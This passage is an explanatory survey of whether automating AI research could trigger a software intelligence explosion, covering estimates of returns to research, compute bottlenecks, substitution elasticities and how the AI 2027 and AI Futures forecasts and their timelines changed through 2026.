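| Language models (mainly running costs) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI, cited by Tadepalli |

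Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The three computer vision estimates also use similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Forethought adjusts such figures by judgement. Methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, might double *r*, and counting new abilities as well as lower costs might double it again, giving a range of roughly 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while the supply of chips was growing, and it would not be growing in a software-only explosion. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the published estimates, and little data supports them.

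### What could be wrong with the estimates

There is very little data for estimating *r*. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Their count of papers is also a poor measure of the research behind these models. A count of language papers would miss work in computer vision, for instance, which inspired the residual connections used in transformers. A count of staff at AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than those staff, so including it might raise *r*.

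Measurements of efficiency are even less certain, and Tadepalli finds that they differ by a factor of about ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency progress would do more to settle whether an explosion would happen than better measurements of everything else in the simulations combined.

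Compute grew along with research labour, so their effects are hard to separate. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If extra chips made many of the discoveries possible, the historical figures overstate what extra researchers could achieve without more compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two thirds of research input, holding it fixed cuts *r* to a third of its value. Their central estimate for language models then falls from 1.9 to 0.6, and each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last.

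Some evidence also suggests that big discoveries need big experiments. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of training compute than when there is little. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues more generally that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. But better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and AIs might learn to draw more from small ones. Of all the objections to a high *r*, the need for big experiments has the largest effect on the result.

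Even if *r* is right, the speed of an explosion depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. Chan and colleagues use averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which imply an *r* of about 1.4, and calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But in those estimates, twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves describe more than doubling as unrealistic. The same calculation gives very different answers under other assumptions:

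| Effect of doubling the researchers | Time until progress is 10 times faster | Efficiency gain needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times the speed | 17 months | about 400-fold |
| 2 times | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.4 times | 44 months | about 15 million-fold |

All three rows have the same *r* and the same first doubling of 4.5 months. The bottom row is less than half as fast as the top one, and it requires far more room for improvement in software.

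Economists designed these equations for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion, research labour might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equations imply that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress immediately, which is impossible because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

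### More AIs or better AIs?

The calculation with *r* treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at AI research. If quality matters more than quantity, the estimates of *r* might be too low, because a smarter AI could make discoveries that no number of weaker ones would. But intelligence may also improve more slowly than efficiency, in which case the estimates are too high.

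Tadepalli therefore replaces the single condition with two. AIs have to become cheap enough to supply more and more labour, and they have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If costs fall but some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast research can go. For example, if every project needs all its steps and humans still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times faster, even if the AIs do their part instantly. If AIs instead learn more tasks without becoming cheaper, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work.

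Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of *time horizon* to estimate how quickly AIs take over tasks. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AIs take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return on the automation side is about 3.5, well above the threshold of 1, but the range is wide, from 0.6 to 8.2. The return on the efficiency side is 1.07, as listed in the table of estimates. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, and in another 37% only the condition on falling costs fails. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations combine uncertain historical figures and leave out the compute needed for training and experiments.

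The estimate for new abilities assumes that harder tasks take longer. This is reasonable for much of software engineering but doubtful for research taste. A good scientist can choose the right question in a minute, while an AI that can program for days may still choose badly. If taste improves more slowly than the length of tasks AIs can complete, people could remain a bottleneck for longer than the estimate implies.

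### How far can software improve?

Returns to research, *r*, can't stay above 1 forever. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months, which no finite set of chips could achieve. Every task takes some minimum amount of computation, and at that limit *r* is 0 because further research can't improve efficiency. An explosion would accelerate until *r* fell below 1, and then slow down.

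Nobody knows how far away the limits are. Forethought argues that they are unlikely to be just above human level. People differ widely in ability, and humans were only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so there is little reason to think humans are close to the maximum. Training the first AIs that can do all AI research will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. This suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that AIs could quickly discover how to achieve it, or that *r* would stay above 1 along the way.

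Forethought cites a study which found that many types of algorithm improved at very different rates over several decades. On large problems, close to half hardly became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI researchers can try another approach when one stops improving, but a new approach may need the kind of original idea that is hardest to automate.

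*AI 2027* relies on two decades of progress. If software efficiency kept doubling every six months, that would be 40 doublings, or a trillion-fold gain. Human researchers would probably slow down long before then, so the scenario requires a smaller gain. But in its GPT-4 example, training cost can halve only 5 to 10 times, so most of the progress would have to come from new abilities. There is no agreed way to measure these and no good estimate of their limit.

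How much room for improvement remains also depends on when AIs take over the research. Human researchers use up some of the easier improvements every year, so Forethought considers a software-only explosion more likely if full automation comes soon.

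## Would limited computing power stop the speed-up?

Better algorithms mostly come from experiments, and experiments need chips. A company that automated its research could have a thousand times as many researchers within months, but it would still have the same data centres, and running the AI researchers would use some of the chips. If the number of experiments limits progress, most of the new researchers will be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-only intelligence explosion, but concludes that a shortage of chips may not matter much until the explosion is well under way.

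AI companies already use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up part of a job helps only until the rest takes up nearly all the time. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. Suppose a research project takes eight weeks of thinking, coding and analysis, plus two weeks of waiting while experiments run. If AIs do the eight weeks' work instantly and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes two weeks instead of ten, which is five times faster. Adding more AIs wouldn't shorten it further.

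If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AIs do 80% of the work 100 times faster than people, the whole job becomes 4.8 times faster, and infinitely fast AIs would raise that only to 5. If even 1% of the work stays as slow as before, research can never become more than 100 times faster.

A skill that AIs lack could also slow the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland rule this out for their superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by defining it as an AI that can do the best human researchers' whole job 30 times faster. An AI therefore doesn't count as an SAR until its weakest important skill is good enough. But the weak skills may take a long time to fix. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that unaided humans would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an SAR. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is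 already an SAR or very close to one. The definition also doesn't specify how many chips an SAR has, so an SAR could still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

Amdahl's law assumes that the experiments always take two weeks. Researchers with plenty of time to think might find an experiment that answers the same question in two days. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how far labour can replace compute.

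### Replacing compute with labour

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using about 7% more compute per researcher, σ is 0.7. A common formula for how the two inputs combine is

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour and α is the weight of compute. *Y*, *K* and *L* all start at 1.

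An elasticity below 1 means that unlimited labour produces only a limited speed-up. The company could have infinitely many researchers, and its stock of chips would still put a ceiling on the pace of progress. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes if compute stays fixed and has the same weight as labour (α = 0.5):

| Elasticity σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
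|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is 0.5. With α = 0.2, the formula then gives a maximum speed-up of 5, the same as in the ten-week project.

One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, software progress could never be more than about six times faster than today. Forethought's full range of economic estimates implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

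The ceiling is lower if compute matters more than labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research input at about two thirds. With that share, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at an elasticity of 0.83.

A ceiling on research speed would also prevent lasting acceleration. Each improvement takes more research than the last, so progress slows once the company can't do research any faster.

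### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The elasticity is above 1 if companies responded by raising compute per employee by a larger percentage than the relative price changed.

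They estimated the elasticity in two ways. The first treats research as a combination of labour and raw compute, and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, and these become more expensive as the models grow, so it measures research compute in units of one leading training run. This gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

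Under the first result, a software-only explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough. Under the second, one could happen only if a fixed number of human researchers could set it off without help from AIs, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used one unit of compute for research for every three it used for training. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is roughly nine units for research for every one for training. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. But a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changes, so the data can't show the effect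 of changing it. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first falls to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests that AI companies run experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper also suggests varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

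### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two in the data behind those estimates, but an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AIs would become smarter and faster as well. Finally, elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research within weeks.

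AI research also offers ways to save compute that a washing-machine factory doesn't have. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how much each would help a company with superhuman coders:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
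| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

Together these make research about 5.8 times faster, which they round down to 5. Concentrating chips has the largest effect. Suppose five teams each have a fifth of a company's chips. Today, giving all of them to the best team might make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If AIs write the code almost instantly, the team can go about five times faster.

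A company can also favour research that needs little compute, such as software that helps a model use tools. Limited computing power would stop the speed-up only if every way of making AI much better needed large experiments.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same number of chips. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers.

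If a useful test has to use 1% as much compute as the best model's training run, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of tests, because the company uses the efficiency gains to train a better model rather than to use less compute. Forethought replies that the number of these near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

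Researchers may also learn enough from much smaller experiments. They already train series of small models, plot the errors against compute and extend the curve to larger models. If an experiment that uses a thousandth of the compute gives the right answer, the company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. However, in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. To affect that, AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting large models' results from ever smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such predictions, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

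### Discoveries that need large experiments

Small experiments are misleading when a method helps only large models. One example is multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Its creators tested it mainly on small models, which had plenty of memory anyway, so the benefit wasn't obvious. It became important once models were much larger.

Josephson and several colleagues looked for this pattern more generally by testing well-known improvements on a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Three methods that work at any size together had the same effect as 3.5 times the compute. Josephson estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times or more, but only for large models, and that methods that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The team tested only one small size of model, so it relied partly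 on earlier papers to decide which methods depend on scale. It also left out fine-tuning and other methods that companies apply after the main training, and these may need less compute to study.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows how much can be done with limited hardware. Its final training run used about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 31 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most useful methods work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a lot of computing.

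Josephson also answers Forethought's point about the past decade. Experiments have become smaller relative to the leading models, but much larger in absolute terms. A "small" test at a leading company may now use hundreds of the best chips, which could be enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale. In a software-only explosion, experiments would stop getting larger.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible reason why the best discoveries need scale. Researchers may have found so many methods for large models because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that suited it. The historical record can't settle this, because companies have never done frontier research for long without adding compute.

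Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. As the earlier table shows, where it falls in this range matters more as labour increases. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1. With a million times the labour, it is 24 times faster at 0.83 and 1,000 times faster at 1. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

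### What *AI 2027* needs from its chips

*AI 2027* accounts for the bottleneck, since Agent-3's vast coding workforce raises the multiplier only to 4. Amdahl's law would give the same multiplier if three quarters of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before.

The multiplier of 50 in September is harder to justify. With about the same compute, each chip has to produce about 50 times as much algorithmic progress as it would with human researchers, and about 12 times as much as it produced in March.

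Extra labour alone probably wouldn't make research 50 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply a human research staff of about 1,700, so Agent-4's 15 million researchers are nearly 9,000 times as many. With equal weights for labour and compute, and an elasticity of 0.83, this makes research 15 times faster. A 50-fold speed-up requires an elasticity of about 0.94, which is higher than any economic estimate in Forethought's range.

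Kokotajlo and Lifland reach large multipliers differently. For the SAR, they first imagine that every human researcher works 30 times faster, which gives each a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. Based on two informal polls, one of which had six respondents, they guess that this cuts progress per hour of thinking to 22% of normal, so research goes about 7 times faster. They multiply this by 3 because there are also 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best human. They then cut the total by about half, to 26, to account for shared blind spots. The total depends heavily on the figure of 7, which becomes about 3 if compute's share of research input is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate. The total then falls to roughly 12.

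Beyond that, most of the gain has to come from choosing better experiments. In the earlier example, 5 of a company's 100 monthly experiments led to an improvement. If its AIs chose perfectly, all 100 would, or 20 times as many. To reach 50 times, the company would also have to run each experiment with 40% of the computing power, or find improvements that are 2.5 times as valuable.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much research taste matters. The answers suggested that a company whose staff all chose experiments as well as its best employee would progress about 3.25 times faster than one whose staff were all at the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland then assume that AIs could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans. They argue that the benefits don't seem to level off among top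 researchers, and that humans are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. The survey covers only differences between people, so it provides little support for such a large extrapolation. Their later multipliers, including 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, depend heavily on that extrapolation.

Experiments also take time. If research still needs the same sequence of experiments, a test that used to take a week must finish in less than three and a half hours at a 50-fold speed-up, and in about five minutes at 2,000-fold. During a three-month training run, research at 50 times the normal pace would make more than 12 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Most experiments in the scenario therefore have to be small and quick, and still reliably predict what will work in a much larger model.

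## How do forecasters turn the feedback loop into dates?

To put a date on superintelligence, forecasters estimate when AIs will be good enough to set off the feedback loop and how long each later stage will take. *AI 2027* made these estimates in two supplements, one on timelines and one on takeoff. Both use a little data but rely mostly on judgement.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

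The takeoff supplement starts from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI help or extra chips, then divide that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which rises along the way.

The first step is from the SC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It depends on what the SC still lacks:

| What the SC lacks | Chance | Time humans alone would need (80% range) |
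|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | none |
| Skills that new practice environments could teach without more compute | 25% | 2 years (1–4) |
| Skills that take much more compute to train, until better algorithms make training cheaper | 30% | about 5 years (2–15) |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from fewer examples | 30% | about 5 years (2–15) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland merge the last three rows into one estimate, with a median of 4 years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. They expect a missing scientific advance to take years but not decades, because game-playing AIs overcame several comparable barriers within about a decade. They also argue that most obstacles serious enough to rule out an SAR in 2027 would have ruled out the SC too.

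The multiplier is 5 when the SC arrives and 25 when the SAR does. At a constant 5, four years of human research would take about ten months. At a constant 25, it would take about two. If the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 by the same percentage with each year's worth of human research, the step takes

(4 / ln 5) × (1/5 − 1/25) ≈ 0.4 years,

or about five months. Adding the 15% chance that there is no gap lowers the median to roughly 0.3 years, which is also what Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives. Their 90th percentile is 0.95 years. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, were more cautious, with a median of 0.55 years and a 90th percentile of 2.1.

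The same formula works for the later steps:

| Step | Humans alone (median) | 80% range | Multiplier | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 1.5–10 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
| SAR to an AI vastly better than any human at AI research | 19 years | 2.3–380 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| From there to artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 95 years | 2.4–1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

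So 118 years of human research would take less than a year. The ranges matter more than the medians here. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of research would take five centuries, so a small chance that the final step is very hard pushes the upper end of the forecasters' range for ASI past 2100.

The three rows are also not fully independent, because Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out returns to research (*r*) from their guess about the first step, then used *r* to estimate some of the later times. If humans would actually need 15 years to get from an SC to an SAR, the times in the later rows would probably be too short as well.

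### When the superhuman coder arrives

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the starting date in two ways. The simpler one extrapolates from METR's measurements of time horizon. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take humans 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. *Timelines Forecast* estimates that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

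They disagreed about how long a time horizon an SC needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland thought an SC should be able to do real work that takes the best engineers six months, and that this was equivalent to a time horizon of about 10 years on METR's tasks.

The forecasters also had to choose a growth curve for the time horizon. If every doubling takes the same amount of time, the horizon grows exponentially. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland gave each of these curves a 45% chance and gave the remaining 10% to a curve on which doublings slow down. The argument for the faster curve is that an AI that can do a one-month project probably needs few new skills to do a two-month project.

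The next table shows how long the time horizon would take to reach various lengths if AIs did not help with the research. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |
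| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

For Lifland's 10-year requirement, the SC would arrive in about April 2031 on the steady curve and April 2028 on the faster one. The full calculation adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and accounts for AIs speeding up the research. With every setting at its median, the dates become September 2028 and January 2027. The feedback loop therefore greatly affects the starting date, even though the supplement covers only the period before the loop is supposed to take off.

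Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts worked for up to eight hours. They expected AIs to match the best humans on it in about 2026. They then estimated how much longer AIs would need to handle real work, which involves bigger codebases, vaguer instructions and several projects at once. Lifland's median estimates for closing these gaps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, and help from AI again shortens that time.

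The first method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027 for the SC. The second gave Lifland 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. After allowing for factors the models left out, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. The most likely single year could still be 2027, because these forecasts have long tails. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and the many late years make his median later even though each one is unlikely.

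### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which mainly criticizes the faster curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the first takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its length at the start. Suppose the best AI in March 2025 could only do tasks that take a human one second, rather than 15 minutes. Reaching a time horizon of 10 years would then take 44 months longer with steady 4.5-month doublings, but only five months longer on the faster curve. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed 10% reduction than on what AIs could do in 2025.

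The data don't determine what the percentage should be. titotal drew two accelerating curves that both fit METR's measurements closely. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal also objected that the simulation treated the 15-minute starting point as exact and that parts of the code did not match the written description. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger who had experimented with the code describes setting the chance of the faster curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

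In AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and didn't think the errors made the model bad. Their argument for some acceleration is reasonable. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually. But this argument doesn't establish when it bends, and a fixed 10% forces it to happen by the end of 2028.

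Lifland had already changed some settings in May 2025 after feedback from readers, which moved the median from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error. In an example where the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with the superhuman coder, the code gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. The error made the model's median for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

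### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both supplements in December 2025 with a single simulation, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an *automated coder* (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC is easier to reach than an SC, which must also work 30 times faster than the company's best engineer and run in 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers.
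2. **Automating research taste.** AIs get better at choosing experiments until they match the best human researcher. Combined with automated coding, this gives an SAR.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AIs improve themselves until they reach ASI or run into limits.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from lower estimates of how much AIs speed up research before they can do all the coding. In the old model, doubling the pace of research made software improve twice as fast forever, which did not account for ideas becoming harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AIs would speed up research early on, partly because of the coding error. Another year came from including the chips that experiments need, one from expecting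 companies' chips and staff to grow more slowly, and one from updated settings, mostly for time horizons. Measured from the steady version of the old curve, the delay is just over three years.

Most of the revision came from better reasoning about the same evidence. AI progress had been somewhat slower than the old settings implied, but this explains less than a year of the delay.

Takeoff is also slower in the new simulations. In the median case, if better research taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in *AI 2027*'s takeoff supplement each took about 30% less time. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. The 17% figure rises to 35% among simulations where the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in 2027, because settings that make AIs useful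 for research early also tend to make them useful later.

The model gave a 26% chance that ASI follows the AC within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AIs that design and build hardware, which Lifland thought could make a real difference within a few years. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines, because hardly anyone had studied what happens after AIs take over the research.

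### A simpler model

One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it can move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa points this out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, and titotal had criticised the same assumption in the earlier model.

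Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts *f*, the share of AI research work that AIs can do. By Amdahl's law, the work left to humans limits the overall speed, so each hour of human labour yields 1/(1 − *f*) times as much research.

A rough version of the calculation starts with Kwa's assumption that AIs could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. To raise that share from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between about 4 and 67. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, with 5-fold growth from better software multiplied by 2.6-fold growth from more compute. If we take the middle of each range, reaching 99% requires about a two-million-fold increase, which would take 5.7 years at this rate, until late 2031. The full model adds diminishing returns, slower growth in chips after 2029 and the extra research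 that AIs make possible, and gives a median of 2032.

Kwa cautiously assumed that AIs never do quite all the work, that their time horizons never become infinite, and that superhuman research taste plays no role. Research output still grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. But because the model leaves out research taste, it can't be used to estimate how fast a takeoff would be after that.

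The two models' agreement is not fully independent, because Kwa borrowed the structure from earlier work and chose the settings by looking at other timelines models and asking other people. Nobody can properly test the model on the past either, since AIs did hardly any AI research before 2025.

### How the forecasts changed

The next table gives the forecasters' medians after they adjusted for what their models leave out. The milestones differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Brendan Halstead joined the forecasters in 2026.

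| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 for the intelligence explosion | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

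In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The time horizon an AC needs can't be measured, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

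By August they preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates the method with Kokotajlo's estimates that AI made coding 2 times faster, that the extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an AC would make coding 20 times faster. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. Kokotajlo's median was earlier because the doublings speed up in the full model.

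Extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift or AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

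The biggest change came in November, when METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's own contribution made overall progress about 1.7 times faster, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

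All of them now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved further, since his median for even the easier AC milestone had been January 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

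Simple extrapolations gave dates for the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also ran the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median SAR date in those simulations was February 2027. Also requiring them to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the simulations that matched the November figure.

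This kind of filtering discards nearly all of the simulations and relies on the few that fit. Its weakness is that it assumes the model is sound and its settings were wrong, when the model might leave out something important or METR's estimate might be too high. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model had missed the speed-up but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

### What the models can establish

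A forecasting model can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people find mistakes, as titotal did. The model can't supply facts nobody has measured, such as how much coding uplift corresponds to an AC or how quickly research taste improves in AIs that don't exist yet.

A better-built model doesn't necessarily give more accurate dates, either. The AI Futures Model corrected several errors in the 2025 supplements and moved the forecast for full coding automation to the early 2030s. Less than a year later, its creators were forecasting an SAR in 2027, much closer to the old model's dates. The old model's errors may have happened to cancel out, and nobody will know which dates were right until the milestones arrive or the predicted dates pass without them.

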